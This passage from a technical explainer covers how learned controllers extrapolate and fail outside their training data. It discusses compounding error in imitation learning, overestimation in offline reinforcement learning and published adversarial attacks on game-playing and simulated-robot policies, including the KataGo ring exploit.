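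The last piece joins −6.75 at x = 1.5 to −16 at x = 2, so its slope is −18.5. Beyond x = 2 the network outputs −16 − 18.5(x − 2).

| State x | Expert's action | Network's action | dx/dt with the expert | dx/dt with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | −10.7 | −11.4 | −5.4 | −6.0 |
| 2 | −16 | −16 | −8 | −8 |
| 3 | −54 | −34.5 | −27 | −7.5 |
| 3.5 | −85.8 | −43.8 | −42.9 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −128 | −53 | −64 | +11 |

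At x = 3 the network pushes less than two thirds as hard as the expert, but the state still returns to zero. The push and the machine's own motion balance at about x = 3.55. If x starts above that value, it grows without limit, and if it starts at 4, it passes every finite value within about 0.07 units of time. A test with starting states up to 3.5 would show no failures.

Denser recordings between −2 and 2 would change little. At best, the last piece becomes the tangent to the expert's curve at x = 2, with a slope of −24, and the balance point moves from 3.55 to 4. Even with perfect data up to x = R, the controller fails beyond 2R. Extending the recordings to x = 3, still at multiples of 0.5, would move the balance point to about 5.5. The range of the recordings therefore matters more than their spacing, particularly since a push, or the policy's own accumulated errors, can take the machine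 outside that range.

### Networks that drift to an average

Networks with many inputs often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets with changes such as blurred faces, or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to move towards a constant close to the best single answer a network could give if it ignored its input. If training minimises squared error, that answer is the average of the training labels. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so confidence usually falls, whereas it rises in the theorem by Hein and colleagues.

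Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Training tunes each layer's weights to the few signal directions that familiar inputs produce. Signals from unfamiliar inputs lie largely outside these directions and weaken from layer to layer, leaving the effect of the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In the trained networks they examined, the biases alone produced roughly the average answer.

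The drift has exceptions. Adversarial images of handwritten digits produced stronger signals than ordinary images and moved the outputs away from the average. A network that estimates age from faces drifted towards the average when the pictures were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. The researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two patterns by attributing them to different conditions. They claim unbounded growth only for regression networks with unlimited outputs and layers that do not rescale their signals, and they note that drift to a constant occurs with many inputs. Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found similar weakening in networks without it.

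A network's response also depends on how the input is unfamiliar. Xu and Hein, with their colleagues, kept the direction of the input fixed and increased its size. A sketch or a blurred photograph has brightness values in the same range as any other picture, but the network may respond weakly to its pattern. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies the output by α, so a network that responds weakly to an input will still produce a large output if that input is scaled up enough. Straight-line growth should therefore occur mainly in policies that read a few speeds and forces, and drift to an average mainly in policies that read camera images.

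Adding a single layer normalisation step to the network can prevent the growth. This step rescales the signals within a layer to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that it keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network within a fixed limit, however far the input is from the training data. In tests on finite networks, outputs with layer normalisation soon levelled off, while plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data. When trained on small proteins and tested on larger ones, networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in a structural measurement, compared with 31% for a plain network.

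Ziomek and colleagues' motivating example is a robot arm whose camera records brighter pixels than any in training, where an extreme voltage could be dangerous. They accept that a bounded extrapolation need not be correct, and a bounded action can also be too weak. If the network's output in the cubic example stayed at −16 for every x above 2, the machine would run away from any start beyond 2.52, the cube root of 16, instead of 3.55.

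### When an average action is safe

In the cubic example, the expert's actions on either side of zero cancel out, so the average action is zero. If the network drifted to that average, the dynamics would become dx/dt = x³, and the state would diverge from every starting point except exactly zero. An average action is safe only if, from every state where the network might drift to it, the machine stays out of danger while the controller holds that action.

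Whether the average command is safe depends on what the commands mean. If a robot arm's commands are joint speeds that average roughly zero, the arm stops, which is usually safe. If they are motor torques, zero torque lets the arm drop. A car whose average steering command is straight ahead will leave the road at a bend. If human drivers passed an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average command steers the car into it.

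Designers can sometimes choose the output a network drifts towards on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues gave an image-recognition system the option of abstaining, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that drifts to the averages will favour abstaining. As the images became less familiar, this system abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. The researchers left open whether the method works for tasks with many steps. A machine in motion may also have no equivalent of abstaining. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air.

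### What the data cannot settle

A better method of fitting would not remove the problem, because the data may not determine how the curve continues. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares x² with the exponential curve 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay close in between. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144.

They also proved a limit on any method that tries to tell two such laws apart from noisy data. Let n be the number of measurements, ε the typical difference between the laws within the range, and σ the size of the noise. Whatever the method, there is at least one of the two laws that it identifies correctly with a probability of at most

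Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0.5 at zero towards 1. With 100 measurements and a difference one tenth the size of the noise, this is 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. More measurements help, but the number needed grows with the square of σ/ε.

These results concern what the data can guarantee. *Into the danger zone* reports a growing body of work in which trained networks extrapolate much further than pessimistic guarantees imply, and studies which assumptions about the true function make that possible.

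### Why uncertainty estimates help only partly

A network can't be right everywhere, so it is useful to know where it is likely to be wrong. A common way to estimate this is with a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread is the estimate of uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, since they have beaten other approximate methods in several independent comparisons.

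But *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that an ensemble measures disagreement between networks without explicitly comparing new inputs with the training inputs. If five networks all learned the cubic controller described above, each would output −34.5 at x = 3, so their spread would be zero despite an error of 19.5. Rocha and colleagues measured a similar effect in ReLU networks that had learned a function falling with the square of the distance from a centre. At unfamiliar distances, the networks' disagreement was only 9% of their error, because they all continued in the same wrong direction.

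Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain that an ensemble estimates how much the answer varies between training runs, so it can't reveal an error that every run shares. Measuring such an error requires the true answer. In their demonstration, the ensemble was wrong in one region inside the training data, but its estimated uncertainty about the model stayed low there. An ensemble's members may also vary less than their different starting weights suggest. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks for graph-structured data converged to nearly the same function and agreed even under shifts that increased their errors.

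Some evidence is more encouraging. In tests on models of turbulent flow, *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) found that an ensemble followed the trend in uncertainty outside the training data better than most alternatives. But the ensemble was overconfident at the edge of that data, which a machine must cross first when it leaves familiar conditions.

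Another approach keeps a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) describes this range with a normal distribution. As an input grows, the gap between the scores still grows, but so does the uncertainty about the gap, and confidence depends on the ratio of the two. The paper proves that, for classifiers with two classes, confidence then levels off below 100%, even if only the last layer's weights have a distribution. A wider distribution lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs, where the classifier is usually right.

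Distance measures compare a new input directly with the training examples. In the cubic example, such a measure would correctly place both x = 3 and x = 3.6 outside the data. It would not show that the machine recovers from only one of them, because recovery depends on the machine's dynamics.

Rocha and colleagues make a stronger objection, based on the function sin(x² + y²). They trained networks on a ring around the origin and tested them further out. Because the function's values repeat, someone who knew the formula could work out the answer at 56.3% of the outer test points from the training data. Those points were on average further from the training data than the rest, so a distance measure ranked them as more doubtful. The researchers call it a false abstention when a distance-based alarm rejects these points. But their networks were about equally wrong on both groups, with average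 errors of 4.43 and 4.21, so it would have been correct to reject the networks' answers. The experiment shows that the data contained information the networks could not use, but it is weaker evidence against using distance measures as alarms for those networks.

### Structure that extends the range

The remaining option is to build in an assumption that holds beyond the data. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on sin(x) between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its error was 155.9% of the typical size of the true values. The error fell to 0.3% when they replaced the input x with sin x and cos x, because every x outside the training range then has the same inputs as some x inside it. Using these inputs assumes that the function repeats. The network with these inputs had an error of 99.8% outside the training range when measured against a polynomial that nearly matches the sine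 inside that range.

The rest of the model must also suit the inputs. The curve x² is a straight line on logarithmic scales. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of noisy data between x = 1 and x = 2 had an error of 3.2% between x = 2 and x = 10, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%.

Building a symmetry into a network extends the range of inputs it can handle only in the directions the symmetry covers. Rocha and colleagues fitted the function that falls with the square of the distance, using networks that receive the distance from the centre but not the angle. The networks' error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at unfamiliar angles, but 4.88 at unfamiliar distances, twice that of ordinary networks. Building in known physics has similar limits. A Hamiltonian neural network learns a formula for a system's energy and derives the motion from it. According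 to Rocha and colleagues, this design conserves the learned energy exactly, but the predicted path can still be wrong because the energy formula is itself a fitted network.

Mirror symmetry, u(−x) = −u(x), is only part of the cubic controller's structure. Building it in would let the network learn from half as many recordings, but the network would still fail beyond x = ±3.55. If the designer supplies the complete structure, by using x³ as the input and fitting a single weight, one recorded action at a nonzero x is enough to find u = −2x³, which works at every x as long as the machine obeys the assumed law.

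Measurements slightly beyond the old range can test such an assumption. Aguilar and colleagues show that data from a narrow strip there can distinguish laws that look alike within the old range. At x = 3, for instance, x² is 9 and 4^(x−1) is 16. With a physical machine, collecting those measurements means operating it where nobody yet knows whether the controller works.

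## Controllers learned only from recorded data

A policy's own small errors can take the machine outside the range of the recorded data, where a controller like the cubic one can fail. The risk is greatest when training relies entirely on recordings, because the policy does not control the machine until training is over. Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning both train this way. Offline reinforcement learning uses recordings that include rewards and is used to find actions better than the recorded ones.

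### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a policy chooses between a few actions at each step, and picks a wrong one with probability ε in the situations that the expert met. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, a run of T steps would contain εT mistakes on average. But a mistake may lead to a situation that the recordings don't cover, where the policy may keep making mistakes until the run ends. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it then spoils at most T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives

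ε·(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε·T(T + 1)/2,

which is at most εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a run contains 0.1 mistakes on average if they don't affect later situations, and up to about 5 if they do.

The εT² limit comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that growth with the square of T does occur in some problems. They also trained a policy to steer a kart in a video game on a track with no barriers. Recording more laps by a human player did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, a cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so the recordings never showed what to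 do right next to an obstacle.

### Asking the expert again

To address this problem, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with a policy trained to imitate the expert's recordings. The policy then performs the task, and the expert gives the correct action for each situation the policy reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. The policy stopped falling off the kart track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

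To see why this removes the extra factor of T, suppose the learned policy controls the first t steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes who acts at a single step. The policy differs from the expert there with probability ε, now measured in the situations the policy itself reaches. If u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, each one-step delay adds at most uε. Over T steps, the policy's total cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most uεT.

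If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the limit grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u may be as large as T, and the limit is εT² again. The guarantee also requires a single policy that can imitate the expert well in all the collected situations. In practice, a half-trained policy has to operate the machine, and an expert has to label what it did.

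The extra factor of T doesn't always appear, even without further help from the expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed policies trained to maximise the probability of the recorded actions. They assumed a deterministic expert that the network can reproduce exactly, and one network for all time steps. Under these conditions, the probability that a run contains any mistake falls in proportion to 1/n for n recordings, regardless of their length. A run with a mistake has a cost of at most T, so the expected cost grows with T instead of T².

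### When every action is slightly wrong

Counting mistakes is not useful when actions are continuous quantities, such as joint speeds. A network almost never outputs the expert's exact value, so its error rate is nearly 100% even if every error is tiny. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the results of Ross, Foster and their colleagues depend on the learner matching the expert exactly most of the time. With continuous actions, the outcome depends on how small errors propagate through the closed loop.

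Suppose each step adds an error of 0.001 and the loop multiplies the existing deviation e by a factor g:

e(t+1) = g·e(t) + 0.001.

Starting from zero, the deviation after T steps is 0.001·(g^T − 1)/(g − 1), or 0.001·T if g is exactly 1.

| Factor g per step | Deviation after 50 steps | Deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00995 | just under 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 138 |

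With g = 1.1, making a policy's errors ten times smaller delays the same deviation by only about 24 steps. Reducing the fitting error therefore helps much less than getting g below 1. But g depends on how the policy reacts to deviations, and recordings of an expert who never deviates contain no information about that.

### Two machines with the same recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound on the error in operation, even for smooth systems in which disturbances die out by themselves. They assume that disturbances also die out when the expert is in control, and that both the system and the expert are deterministic. The learner has n recordings but does not know the system's dynamics. Its policy must be smooth and use only the current state, and any random noise it adds must have the same distribution in every state.

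The core of the proof is a pair of machines like the following. Each has two state variables, x and y, and two commands, u and v.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.95x + 0.3y + u |
| Next y | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | 0.6y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Expert's v | 0.3x | 0 |

Under its own expert, each machine sets x to zero and multiplies y by 0.6 in one step. If the recordings start with x = 0, then x stays at zero and both machines produce the same recordings, with u = −0.3y and v = 0. The recordings don't show how u should respond to x.

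Near zero, a smooth policy that fits these recordings has the form u = kx − 0.3y for some number k. On machine A, this policy multiplies x by 1.2 + k at every step, so the deviation shrinks only if k lies between −2.2 and −0.2. On machine B, it multiplies x by k − 0.95, so k must lie between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of k makes the deviation shrink on both machines. The best compromise, k = −0.125, makes the deviation grow by 7.5% per step on either machine, or about 37-fold over 50 steps.

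Yet both machines settle if they receive no commands. On machine A, a positive x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back. The expert's −0.3y term cancels this natural correction, and the −1.2x term replaces it. A policy that copies only the −0.3y term, the part visible in the recordings, removes the correction without replacing it.

Something still has to move x away from zero. The full proof therefore adds a region of starting states where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that no method can learn exactly from n recordings. The error there, εₙ, gives x its first small value. The result is that some machine of this kind exists on which the policy's expected error in operation is at least a constant times the smaller of

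1.05^T · εₙ  and  1/(ML²),

although an error of about εₙ is achievable on the recordings. L is the limit on the policy's steepness, and M limits how quickly its slope can change. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. The result holds whichever algorithm produced the policy. It would fail if the learner knew the dynamics, because the learner could then consider only policies that stabilise the machine.

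If the machine is unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^T, and no kind of policy avoids it, provided the state has enough dimensions.

These are worst cases, and not every machine with continuous actions behaves this way. Foster and colleagues trained policies on a simulated walking robot and found that the loss in performance did not grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues ran their experiment on a system built to be difficult. As training by behaviour cloning progressed, the error on held-out recordings fell while the error in operation rose. An engineer who stopped training when the held-out error was lowest would have chosen one of the worse policies.

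### Ways around the bound

The proof needs all three restrictions on the policy. Suppose a simpler machine follows x(t+1) = ±1.2x(t) + u(t), with the sign unknown. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = +1.2x brings x to exactly zero within two steps, and x never exceeds 2.4 times its starting size. This policy depends on the time step as well as the current state. A policy that chooses between the same two commands at random has a 50% chance of bringing x to zero at each step. After ten steps it has failed in only one run in 1,024 on average, but in that run x has grown more than 6,000-fold.

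Two popular techniques in robotics lift the same restrictions. In action chunking, the policy outputs several actions, and the robot executes them before the policy receives a new observation. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them into an action, so its randomness can vary with the state. In the experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and adding chunking improved it further. But they proved that rare large errors remain for a broad class of smooth random policies. Under a measure that gives these errors extra weight, the error in operation shrinks more slowly than the error on the recordings as more recordings are added.

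Chunking, in which the policy executes several actions before observing again, has stronger guarantees. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that with long enough chunks, the error in operation is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the task. During a chunk, the policy cannot react to a deviation and make it worse, while the machine's own stability shrinks it. For instance, if the policy's reaction can enlarge a deviation fivefold and the machine then shrinks it by 10% per step, a chunk of 16 steps is enough to cancel the enlargement. Predicting many actions but executing only one before the next observation does not give this protection.

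The guarantee holds only if the machine is stable without the policy. Robot arms often nearly meet this condition, because the policy only sets target positions and a fast conventional controller moves the arm to them. Chunking made performance far worse on a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller.

For machines that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. They add random noise to the expert's commands while the machine is running, but record the commands the expert intended. Half of their recordings contain noise. In the two-machine example, noise would move x away from zero, and the recordings would then show whether the expert responds with −1.2x or +0.95x. The noise pushes the machine furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most data.

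With this mixture, the squared error in operation is at most a constant times T/σ² times the squared error on the recordings, where σ is the size of the noise. Larger noise therefore helps, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the dynamics and the policies are. On the simulated runner, one round of noisy recordings did about as well as DAgger, but recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may not suit robots that do very delicate work.

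### Whether the proofs explain why chunking works

Chunking clearly helps robot arms, but experiments suggest that stability is only part of the reason. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. The table shows success rates on simulated arm tasks. LIBERO-90 is a set of 90 tasks, and the tool-hanging task requires precise insertion.

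| Policy | LIBERO-90 | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks of actions | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action from an older observation | 94.0% | 51.6% |

Delayed policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so chunking can't have helped on LIBERO-90 simply by reducing the number of decisions. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that an older observation contains less accumulated error and so lies closer to the training distribution. They also proved the same limit on error growth for chunking and delays. With smooth dynamics, a policy that reacts to the current state can multiply its error by about 2^T over T steps, while chunks or delays of k steps limit the factor to about (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k = 10, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰, so even the smaller one is far too large to guarantee anything about a real arm.

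Delays also help a policy reproduce human pauses. People who opened a drawer in the demonstrations waited for several steps after reaching the handle. The image looks the same throughout the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image cannot determine when to move on.

On the tool-hanging task, delays recovered only half the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an ensemble-like effect, because a chunking policy learns to predict each action from observations of many ages. When they used the chunking policy to choose one action at a time, with a random delay at each step, success rose to 71.8%.

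In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether errors die out by adding a small error to one action at many points in twelve simulated arm tasks, then replaying the remaining actions unchanged for a total of 24 steps. Depending on the task and the source of the states, the deviation clearly shrank at no more than 5.5% of points and clearly grew at 3% to 31%. At most of the other points, it changed by less than a factor of two. The deviation typically grew quickly for a few steps and then levelled off. Letting the policy respond to new observations often stopped the growth but rarely made the deviation shrink.

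The proof by Zhang and colleagues allows the deviation to grow at first but assumes that it later dies out. Goyal's measurements could have missed a slow decline, so they don't disprove that assumption. Still, his tasks included tool hanging, where chunking helps a great deal even though the deviation clearly shrank at fewer than 2% of points. The stability proof therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gain there.

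### Choosing the best of several wrong estimates

Offline reinforcement learning can fail even before the machine leaves the recorded states. Most methods train a network Q(s, a) to estimate the total future reward after action a in state s. If a recorded action earned reward r and led to state s′, a common training target for its value is

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every possible action a′, but the recordings usually contain only a few of them for any state. For the others, Q is an extrapolation.

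Suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, because choosing the maximum tends to pick an estimate that is too high. With a hundred actions, the highest averages about 2.51.

The training target then passes the overestimate back to earlier states. If every state offers ten such actions and γ is 0.99, the average estimate settles at the value b that satisfies b = 0.99·(b + 1.54), which is about 152, although the true value is zero. A policy that could try the overvalued action would earn less than predicted, and training would then lower the estimate, but this correction can't happen when the recordings are fixed.

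Errors are usually larger for unfamiliar actions, which makes the problem worse. For example, suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero, and the estimation errors are typically of size 0.1 for nine familiar actions and 1 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar action has the highest estimate about 44% of the time, compared with 10% if all the errors were equally large. In those cases, its value is overestimated by about 0.9 on average.

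For continuous actions, many algorithms search for the action with the highest Q by following the gradient of Q with respect to the action. An attacker who knows a classifier's weights uses the same kind of gradient to alter an image. The training algorithm is in effect searching for inputs on which the network is wrong, and without a limit on the perturbation it can move far from the recorded actions.

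### Conservative estimates

Conservative methods make the algorithm less likely to choose unfamiliar actions. One approach subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each action's estimated value. In the example with nine familiar actions and one unfamiliar one, a multiple of 2 cuts the chance of picking the unfamiliar action from 44% to less than 3%. But the penalty also makes the algorithm reject good unfamiliar actions. If the unfamiliar action were truly better by 1, the algorithm would pick it only 17% of the time, compared with 80% without the penalty. The method also needs a usable estimate of uncertainty, which ensembles don't always provide.

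Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the need for a separate uncertainty estimate. In its best-known form, it adds the following term to the training error for each recorded state s and action a:

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and α sets the strength. Reducing this term lowers all the estimates, the highest ones most, and raises the estimate for the recorded action. An unrecorded action can then keep a high value only if the rewards in the data support it strongly enough. Implicit Q-learning, from Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues in 2021, avoids the maximum over all actions. It estimates how good the better recorded actions are without ever evaluating an unrecorded one.

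These methods deal with unrecorded actions in recorded states. Compounding error takes the machine to unrecorded states, where there are no recorded actions to favour. The lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues therefore also applies to offline reinforcement learning, even when the algorithm knows the rewards. In the two-machine example, the recordings contain no states where x is nonzero, so no penalty on values could help the algorithm learn the right response to x.

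### Planning in a learned model

Recordings can also be used to train a model that predicts the next state and reward. A planner then searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. Suppose it chooses between ten equally good actions at each of 20 steps, and the predicted rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. For a plan picked at random, the errors partly cancel, and the predicted total is typically off by about 4.5 in either direction. The planner, however, picks the action with the most favourable error at every step. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54, so the chosen plan looks about 20 × 1.54 ≈ 31 better than it is.

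Errors in the predicted motion can be more dangerous. Suppose a ReLU network has learned the x³ part of the earlier machine, dx/dt = x³ + u, from recordings between −2 and 2. At best, it extrapolates beyond x = 2 along the tangent 12x − 16. The planner earns more reward for holding x higher, and the motor can push back with a force of at most 40. The model predicts that this force can hold the machine at up to x = 4.67, but the true limit is x = 3.42. Because the model underestimates the motion, the planner chooses 4.67, where x³ is about 102, and the machine runs away.

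A planner can reduce this risk by subtracting a penalty where the model is uncertain, or by keeping its plans short and close to recorded states. Replanning from the latest measurement at every step is not enough on its own, because a planner using the same model would still set 4.67 as the target until x had passed 3.42. Retraining the model on those measurements could correct the error early enough, since at x = 3 the measured motion is already 27 where the model predicts 20, and the motor can still bring the machine back.

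## Game players and simulated robots under attack

A policy trained by reinforcement learning acts in a game or simulator while it learns, so its training includes many of the situations its mistakes lead to, which recordings of an expert leave out. It can still fail when somebody looks for situations that training missed. Researchers have searched for such situations by altering what the policy observes and by controlling another player in the same world.

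### Altering what the policy observes

The attack on Pong described earlier was part of a test on four Atari games. Huang and colleagues trained policies with three algorithms. Each policy received the last four screens as 28,224 brightness values, and the fast gradient sign method altered those values. A change of 0.001 per value, about a quarter of one brightness step, often cut the score by half or more. Concentrating the same total change on a few pixels lowered scores further. In Pong, this version of the attack drew a false ball below the real one.

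Their attack handled each screen separately. It searched for the change that would most reduce the probability of the policy's preferred action, regardless of how much the resulting mistake would hurt the player's performance.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out a model that includes this cost. The machine is in its true state s. The attacker replaces the observation with ν(s), which must lie in an allowed set B(s), usually all readings within ε of the true ones. The policy chooses its action from ν(s), but the machine moves on from s. For a fixed policy, the lowest expected total reward that an attacker can force from state s satisfies

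V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of [ r + γ·V(s′) ].

Here ŝ is the false observation, and the reward r and next state s′ result from the true state and the action that the policy takes when given ŝ. The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the future reward, which the attacker can still reduce.

An attacker who only maximises the error at each step ignores how errors accumulate. Suppose a vehicle's control loop shrinks any deviation from its path by 5% per step, and a false reading can shift the vehicle by up to 1 cm per step to either side. Both directions change the action equally, so this attacker has no reason to prefer one. Alternating between them keeps the vehicle within about 0.5 cm of its path, and choosing at random typically puts it about 3 cm off. Always shifting it left moves it towards 20 cm off, where the 5% correction equals the 1 cm added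 at each step.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to find such attackers. The fixed policy is part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is the change to the observation, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. It learns by trial and error, so it doesn't need the policy's weights. The table shows average rewards per episode (one complete run of the task) for four simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. The perturbation limit is the same within each row.

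| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action at each step | Attacker trained over whole episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

The negative rewards came from robots that the attacker had tricked into moving backwards. The next most damaging attack also used an estimate of future reward, which supports the explanation above. Even the trained attacker may miss the worst sequence of errors, so the last column is only an upper limit on the worst-case reward.

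The steepness of a network explains only part of this vulnerability. The 2021 paper also describes a small grid world where the policy is an exact table rather than a network. An attacker who could shift the observed position by one cell made this policy hit a trap repeatedly. A policy with a small memory of earlier observations almost eliminated the effect. The 2020 paper proves that under attack there may be no single policy without memory that is best from every state, and that choosing actions at random can beat every fixed rule.

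### Attacking as an opponent

Attackers often can't tamper with a policy's sensors, but they can still act where the sensors will detect their behaviour. Gleave and colleagues trained attackers of this kind for 20 million steps, against simulated humanoids that had trained for at least 680 million.

To find out why an attacker that never stood up could beat the runner, researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. This change raised an ordinary blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%. But the runner won 99% of games against the attacker on the ground, after losing 86% with its normal view. The attacker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, and hardly obstructed it physically.

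The method worked less well where the rules restricted the attacker. In sumo wrestling, a player who falls loses, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two other opponents, less often than ordinary players did. Humanoids were more vulnerable than four-legged robots, whose policies receive fewer numbers describing the opponent.

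These humanoids were not very good at their games, so they might have been vulnerable because they lacked skill. Go allows a test on a highly skilled player, because the open-source program KataGo plays it far better than any human. In Go, two players place stones on a board, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Visits, the number of search steps per move, measure how much the program searches.

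In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers that could make only legal moves and could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

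The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is well above the best human players. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

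For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but such games rarely contain rings like these, so it overgeneralised.

The attacker plays Go badly. Amateurs beat it, and a test on a public Go server confirmed that even novices can. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. But Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its strategy from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and he also beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used the strategy against several more programs. Many programs therefore share the weakness, even though the attacker's exact moves worked well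 only against KataGo.

### Penalising sharp changes

One defence makes the policy less sensitive to its input. During training, the algorithm estimates how much the action could change if each visited state were perturbed within the allowed limit, and adds a penalty for large changes. The penalty has an effect similar to requiring the policy to have a small Lipschitz constant, but only near the training data.

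Zhang and colleagues justified the penalty in 2020 with a bound on the reward an attacker can take away. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected its constant. In their version, the loss is at most

2R/(1 − γ)² · D,

where R is the largest reward in a single step and D measures how much an attacker can change the policy's action probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change, averaged over the states the policy visits. With γ = 0.99, this is 20,000·R·D. But total discounted reward always lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack can cost more than 200R. The bound therefore says nothing unless D is below 1%. It gives a reason to reduce D but no useful guarantee for most policies.

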